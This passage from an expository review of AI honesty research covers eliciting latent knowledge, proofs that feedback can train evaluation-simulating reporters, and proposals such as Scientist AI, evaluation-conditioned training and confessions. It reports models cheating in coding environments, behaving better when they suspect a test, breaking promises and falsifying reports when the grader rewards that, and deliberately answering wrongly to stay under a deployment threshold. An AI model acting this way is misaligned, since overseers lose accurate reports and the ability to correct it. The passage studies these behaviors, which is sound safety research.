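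A quick experiment by another forum user suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a programming environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. In other environments, Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated and then described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which at first made the grader's accusations look like errors.

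The author calls these results very tentative, and they concern cheating more than factual honesty, but they still matter for interpreting future system cards. Recognizing a closed-book quiz doesn't give a model the answers, though it might change how readily the model guesses. MASK is more vulnerable to test recognition, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test could score well and still give in to the same pressure from a real operator.

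## Eliciting latent knowledge when people cannot check the answer

Every test described so far relied on someone who knew, or could look up, the right answer. That isn't possible for some of the questions people would most like to ask an advanced AI system, such as whether a plan it recommends would do damage that no instrument records. The system may know something about this that people cannot observe, which researchers call latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the standard version of the problem of getting a system to report such knowledge. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, and wanted a training method that would keep working however capable the system became.

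### The guarded vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't follow how the system operates the equipment. The system contains a predictor that uses recent footage and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would approve of.

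Some sequences lead to good footage without protecting the diamond. A thief might swap it for a fake, or someone might tamper with the camera. To forecast the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor must internally represent the tampering in some way. In this sense the system knows about the tampering, though nobody watching the footage does.

The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure what had happened, for instance with a weak AI operating the vault, and hope that it also answers honestly in situations people can't follow.

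This training could produce two very different reporters. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator checks where the diamond is. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The table gives their answers to the question about the pedestal.

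| What happens | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a crude fake | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

Only the first three situations can go into the training data, because people would label the last one wrongly. Both reporters get all three right, so the data doesn't favor either, even though the last situation is the one people need a reporter for.

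Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 situations in ways the human simulator can predict, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels while the direct translator matches only 9,900, so training favors the human simulator.

Cases in the last row also become more common as the system improves, because a stronger system can find more plans that people can't see through. Successively larger models could therefore score better on the first three rows while the questions outside those rows became more numerous and important.

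### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better method through a kind of game. One side proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a plausible case in which that training would still produce a bad reporter. A single plausible case is enough to reject a proposal. They chose this strict standard because they feared a method that worked on human-level systems could fail soon afterward, leaving too little time to find another.

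One proposal was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person, and then supply the labels. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software weaknesses that the observer doesn't think to check. A reporter that imitates the observer would get this case wrong, but one that imitates an ideally thorough person who checks all hundred would get it right. The second reporter would fail only on attacks that rely on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the vault's electronics.

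People could also use AI assistants to learn enough science to understand those attacks, but training a network to predict well may take much less compute than discovering explanations that people can follow. For instance, a program that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With any realistic amount of compute, the vault system would probably know some things its supervisors had not learned.

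The most ambitious proposal was to have a computer search for the model of the world that predicts best and have people adopt it. Even if this works, the best model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case people could not use it to label anything they care about. Christiano and colleagues call finding this correspondence "ontology identification" and treat it as a crucial part of the problem.

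If no dataset separates the reporters, developers might use some property other than score to favor the direct translator. The direct translator can distinguish situations that look the same on camera, while the human simulator must give the same answer for both. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but gives the counterexample of a reporter that randomizes its answers.

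These arguments show what could go wrong but give little indication of how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues thought honest generalization plausible, since the predictor already models the scene and direct translation may be the most natural way to use that model. A human simulator also has to model a person's reasoning. This may add little difficulty for a language model, however, because pre-training on human text already teaches it what people tend to believe. The main dispute is over which reporter is easier to learn, and the answer could differ between systems.

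### A proof about feedback

In 2021 the three researchers hoped to make significant progress within a year toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Friedl and colleagues gave the clearest formal account of the difficulty in June 2026, when they proved a limit on what feedback can achieve.

Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same reports, so they can reward it for stating the temperature correctly. No instrument measures sunshine, but sunshine affects the temperature, so the reporter may be able to infer it even though its developers can't directly check the answer.

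Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for a person or system that has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but observable for Johann Galle, who saw it through a telescope in 1846. In eliciting latent knowledge, "latent" means latent for the questioner, who may have the same data as the AI but be unable to interpret it, as when a drone streams raw laser measurements to its operator.

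The mathematics uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. Let $Y$ be the variable in question and $o$ what the agent observes. An answer $y$ is honest if

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

where $P_A$ is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. An answer is truthful if it is actually correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate is honest when he repeats a call that happens to be wrong. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he sincerely, and mistakenly, believes that someone bribed the linesmen.

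This definition of honesty requires only a best guess. If the weather reporter thinks there is a 40% chance of sun, 35% of cloud and 25% of fog, "sun" is the honest answer, even though the sun is probably not shining. An agent could be honest in this sense without ever revealing how unsure it was. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models mostly assert facts instead of reporting probabilities, but for self-knowledge we would also want a model to report its uncertainty.

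An agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward however conditions change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, while the reward depends on the real weather. A robustly capable reporter that learns of the fault stops trusting the gauge and infers the wind from the other measurements.

One of their theorems seems to favor the optimistic extrapolation. If the agent observes enough to determine the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers who reward true answers are then also rewarding honest ones, but in practice developers reward answers that some evaluator believes are true.

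An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would give. The term broadens "human simulator" to include evaluators that are programs. Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

For example, suppose an agent has to say whether a program is correct, and it is rewarded when its answer matches the verdict of the engineer who grades it. The agent is 80% sure that the program contains a subtle bug, but 90% sure that the engineer will find no bug. It therefore expects more reward for answering "correct", which has a 90% chance of matching the engineer's verdict, than for answering "incorrect", which has a 10% chance, even though it believes the program is probably incorrect.

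Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer judges programs perfectly but enters the wrong verdict on 10% of them by accident, "incorrect" matches the recorded verdict with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

and the honest answer still pays best. In practice, whether a mistake counts as random may depend on how capable the agent is. A small model might have no idea which bugs the engineer tends to miss, so it can do no better than report its own judgment. A larger one might learn the pattern. Greater capability could in this way make a system less honest under exactly the same feedback.

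### What the proof excludes and what it leaves open

The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes at all during training. Let $D$ be the agent's answer, $E$ the evaluator's verdict and $y^*$ the answer that the agent's observations make most likely. Compare two goals the agent might acquire:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{U} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D = E \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

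In training the evaluator is always right, so $E$ and $y^*$ agree and the same answers are best under both goals. An agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ therefore gets a perfect score, which gives no reason to change it. In any situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong, the answer that earns 1 under $U$ earns 0 under $\tilde{U}$, and vice versa. A training method that does not distinguish between agents with equal training scores may therefore produce either the honest agent or the evaluation simulator. This requires only that the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training data, which is surely true of every real evaluator.

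Feedback that depends only on behavior therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent. However, the theorem gives no probability that training goes wrong, and one could prove something similar about many ordinary skills. Examples of addition with up to six digits fit both the rule "add correctly" and the rule "add correctly up to six digits, then answer zero", yet nobody would expect a model to learn the second rule. Honesty is a harder case because the rival rule, giving the answer that the evaluator expects, is a natural one that developers reward on every example.

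Training could therefore succeed without anyone being able to prove it in advance. Developers could also choose between agents using something other than their behavior, such as their internal activity. Friedl and colleagues leave this kind of feedback to future work. But their setting is also easier than the real one, because they assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This removes the difficulty about "diamond" and "robber" that made the most ambitious proposal of 2021 fail.

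### Evidence that training favors the grader

Since the theory allows either outcome, experiments have to show which outcome real training favors. This is hard to test because a system that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high grade behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

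Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on roughly 9,000 invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and textbook passages. One copy learned, for example, that OpenAI's automated grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the models had no behavior to imitate. If both copies then write code in whichever style they believe the grader prefers, they are following the grader over the leadership.

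Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked as well. When the researchers showed some models a conflict between a grader and its users, the models recognized a test and sided with the users because they thought this would earn a better grade. Documents about a single party also gave misleading results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want the style too.

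To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please either the grader, the leadership or users, so they knew which party the test should pick out. It picked out the right party for the grader and leadership versions. The result for the user version was less clear, because that version leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, which may explain the result, but small gaps in the grader's favor still deserve caution.

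The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run that improved the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones. Behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. The increase in following the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but results were mixed on two other sets.

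In the promise task, the model had to assure a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its work only by using that tool. This time the documents concerned honesty. Either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
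|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs. Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds early in training and multiplied them by 68 late in training. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

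The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues point out that such honesty depends on the grader, so nobody can predict what the model would do without a grader, or with one that can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one. The model faces one of these situations when people cannot check its answers. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure would have missed this dependence and called the model trustworthy.

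The experiment is limited evidence about deployed systems, because OpenAI never released these checkpoints and safety training might have changed the result. The 87% is also close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before reading any documents, so most of the shift came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. Because the checkpoints come from one training run, they show an effect of more reinforcement learning, but not whether a larger model would behave better or worse.

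Further training that taught models to cheat by exploiting flaws in their tests had a similar effect, though its size apparently depends a good deal on the model. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers methods that use only a model's behavior, so a natural alternative is to examine its internals. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. Two systems that give identical answers may therefore differ internally in ways researchers can detect. To extrapolate, we also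 need to know whether internal signals of knowledge get clearer as models grow.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* with facts about football players, films, cities and songs. They gave a model the start of a statement, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and used a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity) to predict whether the model would recall the rest. They counted a fact as known if the correct words were mostly among the model's 500 most likely next tokens, and as forgotten if they were mostly in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. The table shows the results on held-out facts for four models from the Pythia family, which was built for comparing models of different sizes. The baseline is the score from always predicting the more common label.

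| Pythia model | Probe accuracy | Baseline | Gain over baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1.4 billion | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 points | 0.84 |
| 6.9 billion | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 points | 0.86 |
| 12 billion | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 points | 0.85 |

The gain over the baseline rose steadily with model size because the baseline fell, not because the probes became more accurate. Larger models had forgotten fewer of the facts, so the two labels were more evenly balanced and the baseline was lower. Tamoyan and colleagues nevertheless present the rising gain as a sign that larger models develop more robust internal signals. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the balance of labels, jumped between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then stayed flat. The signal seems to need a model of a certain minimum size and to improve little beyond it.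 Tamoyan and colleagues draw much the same conclusion at the end of their paper, and add that the signal appears early in training and soon stops improving.

Results from a second model family, Google's Gemma 2, support the same conclusion. AUROC was 0.90 for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model, and the gain over the baseline was smaller for the larger one. The definition of a known fact is also very broad. It includes cases where the model ranks the right word 400th and would almost never say it, so these probes detect weak signs of the answer more than the ability to give it.

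Probes of this kind learn from facts with known answers, here taken from the Wikidata database. On an uncheckable question there are no such labels. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without them. Their probe assigns a probability $p$ to a statement $s$ and to its negation, and training minimizes

$$\bigl[\,p(s) - (1 - p(\text{not } s))\,\bigr]^2 + \min\bigl\{p(s),\, p(\text{not } s)\bigr\}^2$$

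The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from making the first zero by assigning 50% to every statement. Training uses no labels for which statements are true, so the probe cannot learn an evaluator's mistakes from them. Tamoyan and colleagues list this work among several studies that found truth and falsehood along distinct directions in a model's internal activity.

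However, properties other than truth also have this kind of consistency. A careful person who accepts a statement rejects its negation, so a probe that tracked what such a person would believe could get a perfect score. So could a probe that swapped true and false. Removing the evaluator removes one reason to learn the human simulator but doesn't rule it out.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later tested whether probes can recover knowledge that a model's answers conceal. It used 12 datasets to fine-tune models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The best method still depended on labels, because it used supervised training on pairs of contrasting statements.

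This is encouraging because it shows that training a model to answer falsely need not erase what it knows or make that knowledge unreadable. But the researchers trained the model to answer falsely in response to a simple trigger, after it had learned the truth. The result might not hold for a model that learns to give misleading answers over a long course of reinforcement learning, or for one that knows things no label covers.

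Access to a model's internals also doesn't solve the original problem by itself. The 2021 reporter had full use of the predictor's internal computation and could still be a human simulator. A probe trained on answers that people can check faces the same ambiguity, because the model's internal activity may represent both what is true and what people believe. Where the two coincide, the labels don't determine which one the probe learns to read. A probe is simpler than a full reporter and may be unable to do the reasoning needed to imitate a person, but if the model has already done that reasoning, the probe only needs to find the result.

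### Questions that time will settle

Some questions have no answer key when someone asks them but get one later. We can score an election forecast once the votes are counted. A computer can check a formal proof of an open mathematical problem step by step, even if nobody knew beforehand whether the result was true. These questions are useful for testing latent knowledge because their answers don't depend on what people believed when the questions were asked.

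AI systems have become very good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant ($p = 0.935$). Individually, the best four people still beat every bot. The table gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season, where zero would be a tie.

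| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap almost disappeared within a year, though anyone extrapolating from the first four seasons would have predicted that it would last and perhaps grow. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville (2026) withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament that August.

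ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, provides similar evidence. In July 2026 its operators concluded that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time.

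These results measure overall accuracy, not how well calibrated the underlying models are. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most of the winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the resulting probabilities statistically, and keep them between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum limits the penalty for a confident mistake. If builders have to add these steps to the models to win, some of the bots' calibration probably comes from the builders' knowledge of past results, as it would for the overconfident model B at the start. Builders can improve calibration this way only where past results exist.

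If a future model produces excellent forecasts without any such help, that would show it can assess its own uncertainty on questions whose answers it couldn't have memorized, because nobody had them yet. This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than any closed-book quiz. But a very good human simulator would also match the best people, since it would give the probabilities that expert forecasters give. The informative questions are those on which the system and the experts disagree. If experts give 30% to each of 200 events, the system gives 60%, and about 120 of them happen, then the system knew something that the experts did not, and reported it.

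Even this wouldn't be enough for the vault. The predictor there already forecasts accurately what the camera will show. People could check thousands of its forecasts against the footage and find perfect calibration, and the diamond could still be a fake. Christiano and colleagues assumed a well-calibrated predictor from the outset, but forecasts of what people will see don't establish what is really there. In the same way, a system trained to forecast official statistics learns to predict what the agency will publish, whether or not the agency counted correctly.

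Calibration rewards like RLCR's encourage honesty only when an outcome arrives and the answer can be scored against it. Similarly, an auction can make bidders reveal what an object is worth to them only if the auctioneer hands over the object. Friedl and colleagues note that eliciting latent knowledge requires more, because the system has to stay honest even when no reward depends on its answer.

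Good calibration on questions with known answers justifies trusting a system on some questions whose answers are unknown. Suppose a company asks a system 10,000 questions that are each expensive to investigate, then picks 100 at random and investigates those. If the system gave each answer 90% confidence and about 90 of the 100 prove correct, the company can expect roughly 90% of the others to be correct, with a standard error of about three points. This works because the company chose the questions at random and the system could not tell which ones would be chosen.

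Organizers of forecasting tournaments pick questions with a clear outcome and a known date, so the questions that get answers differ systematically from those that don't. Formal proofs have a similar limitation, because a question is settled only if a person or program finds a proof. The computer also checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not capture what people meant to ask.

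In the case that matters most for safety, the AI system itself may influence whether people learn the answer. If they ask whether a new system is pursuing a hidden objective, the clearest evidence would be the system acting on that objective. A system that hid its objective well would leave the question unresolved, so people would get answers only about systems that hid theirs badly or had none.

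## Training systems to report honestly: three proposals

Training can't reward an answer for being true if nobody can tell whether it is, so some researchers have tried to change what training rewards. They have proposed building a predictor with no incentive to favor any particular answer, telling a model how good its evaluator is, and having a model write a separate report in which it isn't penalized for reporting its faults. Each proposal relies on a different form of self-knowledge, so each would fail differently if self-knowledge stopped improving.

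### A predictor with no stake in its answers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. Its central part takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. They worry that a model trained to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing evaluators then teaches it to influence people instead of informing them.

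Before training, a preprocessing step would turn every source into statements that are certainly true. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would stay as plain facts, and almost everything else would become a record that someone made a claim. For example, a flat-earth website's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the website said so in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

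The predictor learns by explaining these records. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed X, one of the proposed statements has to be "X is true". The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and training favors estimates that help explain the records. The predictor therefore practices judging whether claims are true, as well as predicting what people say, without anyone labeling the claims.

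The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing all the records:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ the context, $D_n$ the set of $n$ records and $P_0$ the prior, which favors simpler descriptions of the world. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches this target on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because only the evidence and the prior determine its answers, though those answers can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

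They call it disinterested because its training ignores the effects of its answers. Suppose people ask a system whether a bank will fail this month. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared error is about 0.048 for the first and 0.010 for the second. A system whose reward depends on how its forecasts turn out would therefore do better by announcing 99%, even though this would almost certainly ruin the bank.

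Scientist AI's developers would fix the dataset in advance and never reward or select a version of the predictor based on the effects of its released answers. The predictor would still estimate the effect of each possible announcement, but ordinary code outside it would choose which one to release, using written criteria that people can audit.

That code also acts as a guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm adds about 0.7. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks from individually acceptable releases could add up. Ten releases that each added 0.5 would raise a 1% risk to 60%.

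### Reasoning in explicit statements

The guardrail depends on the predictor's estimates of harm, so it would fail if the predictor expected harm but reported none. The proposed defense is to express the reasoning behind an estimate as explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another.

Suppose the question is whether a new drug will raise patients' liver enzymes, and the Explainer proposes the statement that the drug damages the liver. The predictor gives that statement 60%. It gives raised enzymes a 70% chance if the drug damages the liver and 10% if it doesn't. Its answer then has to be

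$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

If the predictor answered 5%, its probabilities would be inconsistent, which training penalizes. Lowering the chance of liver damage to zero would not make 5% consistent, because the answer would still be 10%. The predictor would also have to misstate how often enzymes rise in healthy livers, which many other records constrain.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that $R$ is tiny because harm takes so many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training favors harm. They give the example of a hypothetical harm that requires the predictor to wrongly approve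 10,000 chatbot messages. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny number depends on it almost entirely. A predictor with one mistaken belief, that gradual flattery is harmless, would make all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in 1,000 held that belief, the share would be one in 1,000. Firmly held errors, which seem to survive as models grow, could easily be of this kind.

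### Does the proof about feedback cover the predictor?

Friedl and colleagues remark that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. Their theorem concerns question-answering systems and training methods that can't distinguish an honest system from one that simulates its evaluator. It doesn't assume that the system has plans or goals, so building a system without them doesn't by itself solve the problem.

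Bengio and colleagues reply that their design solves part of the problem. Because the predictor uses the same language for observed and unobserved matters, people can ask about X itself instead of what someone would say about X, and the stated reasoning has to contribute to accurate predictions. But they concede that the problem is "not fully resolved", since the predictor's internal activity could contain beliefs that are never stated. They argue that a hidden optimizer would either show up in the explanations or require coordinated errors, which their theorem implies are unlikely.

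The two positions conflict less than they seem. No evaluator grades the predictor's answers, so training contains no verdicts to imitate. If training reached its exact target, the predictor would also report the posterior on unobserved statements. But most of the records still come from people. The statement "the drug damages the liver" could come to mean either that the drug does so or that a careful expert would conclude it does. Both readings explain the articles experts write, and they differ only on damage no expert could detect.

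The records don't determine which reading the predictor learns, so that depends on the preference for simple explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the literal reading because a single fact can explain measurements, paraphrases and many people's claims at once. That is plausible, but it is much like hoping that the direct translator is easier to learn than the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or someone's claim about it.

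They have not yet trained such a predictor. They specify what the preprocessing must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The design doesn't start from an existing language model, though they suggest fine-tuning one as an early test. Their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit. One result is that the predictor will almost never be, say, 95% sure when the posterior is below 90%, but this follows almost immediately from their assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior.

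This proposal requires the most self-knowledge of the three because it needs calibrated probabilities about things nobody can observe. If calibration stopped improving, or held only on familiar questions, the predictor could underestimate an unusual harm and the guardrail would release the answer. The design calls for wide margins and for abstaining when approximation error is large, but this helps only if the system can tell that its error is large.

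### Answering for a better judge

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that feedback will be flawed and tell the model how it is flawed. Each training example includes a plain-language label describing the evaluator, such as its political leaning or how easily a user can sway it. After training, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model learns how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator and extrapolates to the better one. For the guarded vault, developers might label the training examples as judged by someone who saw only the camera footage, then ask for the answer that would satisfy someone able to inspect everything.

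The method supplements ordinary post-training, and the group tested it on two small tasks. In one, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on articles written from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time they used the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training, and an AI grader judged how evenly the model treated requests from opposing sides.

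In the other, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant had to say whether a user's one-digit addition was right, and the reward simulated an evaluator who could be talked into accepting wrong sums. If the sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The label showed the evaluator's suggestibility, which was set to 0% at test time.

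The table compares correct labels with no labels and with shuffled labels, which control for the effect of the extra text. A false positive means accepting a wrong sum.

| Training | Even-handed answers | Refusals | False positives, addition | Accuracy, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 82.0% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
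| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels clearly helped in both tasks. In the political one, the original assistant was the most even-handed, and training on the biased articles made it less so. Correct labels recovered a little under half of that loss. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, was closely related to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had written the training articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

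The addition result is an average of nine runs that varied widely. In three of them, the model never stopped agreeing with wrong sums. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%.

The addition reward also makes the extrapolation easier than it sounds. If the values of $s$ were spread evenly, they averaged 1, so a model without labels got the same average reward for accepting a wrong sum as for correcting it, and always agreeing was one of its best policies. With labels, correcting the user earned more reward whenever $s$ was below 1, which was about half the time. The model had already learned to be honest with the less suggestible evaluators, and the 0% label required the same behavior. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow such labels, but it gives less evidence about whether a model can work out what a much better evaluator would want.

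To have the self-knowledge this method needs, a model must know the answer and also have a correct idea of a judge who would recognize it. A 7-billion-parameter model can add single digits, and it has read plenty about what "unbiased" means. But when the judge has to see what no person can see, a model might imagine only a cleverer, better-informed human. It would then report what that human would believe, and the answer would look like a success.

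Greater capability could help or hurt. A larger model may have a better idea of an ideal judge, but may also be better at noticing that no such judge exists. Højmark and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning made o3 depend more on its beliefs about the grader. This might make labels more powerful, though presumably only if the model believes them.

### Rewarding a separate confession

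OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, to write a second output called a confession. The method doesn't require the main answer to be honest. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

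A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

The reward model has no answer key either, so the model might learn to deceive it too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly but a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so that cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, it can point to the line that fools the tests, which is easy to write and easy to check. If $h$ is the chance that the reward model accepts an honest admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more reward on average whenever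 $h > d$.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both outputs. The task was to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which increasingly fooled the judge because it counted badly. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence that a flawed judge can still reward honesty, at least for faults that are obvious once someone points them out.

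Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations it failed to confess would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to say so outright after training, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Training changed little in cases where the model had behaved well, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that training just made the model more likely to confess to anything.

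After training, results got worse on one test. In this test, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. Many of these cases were borderline, but the motive is what people would want to know about a system with a hidden objective.

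Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, took a different approach, training models to make factual errors and then admit them. When later questioned, the models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when prompted with pressure to conceal them. Training models to admit one kind of fault can therefore make them more likely to admit another, though these models had been trained to make the errors they practised admitting.

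### Faults a confession cannot catch

Almost all the missed confessions that OpenAI examined came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model didn't realize it had made, and a model can confess only to what it recognizes as a fault.

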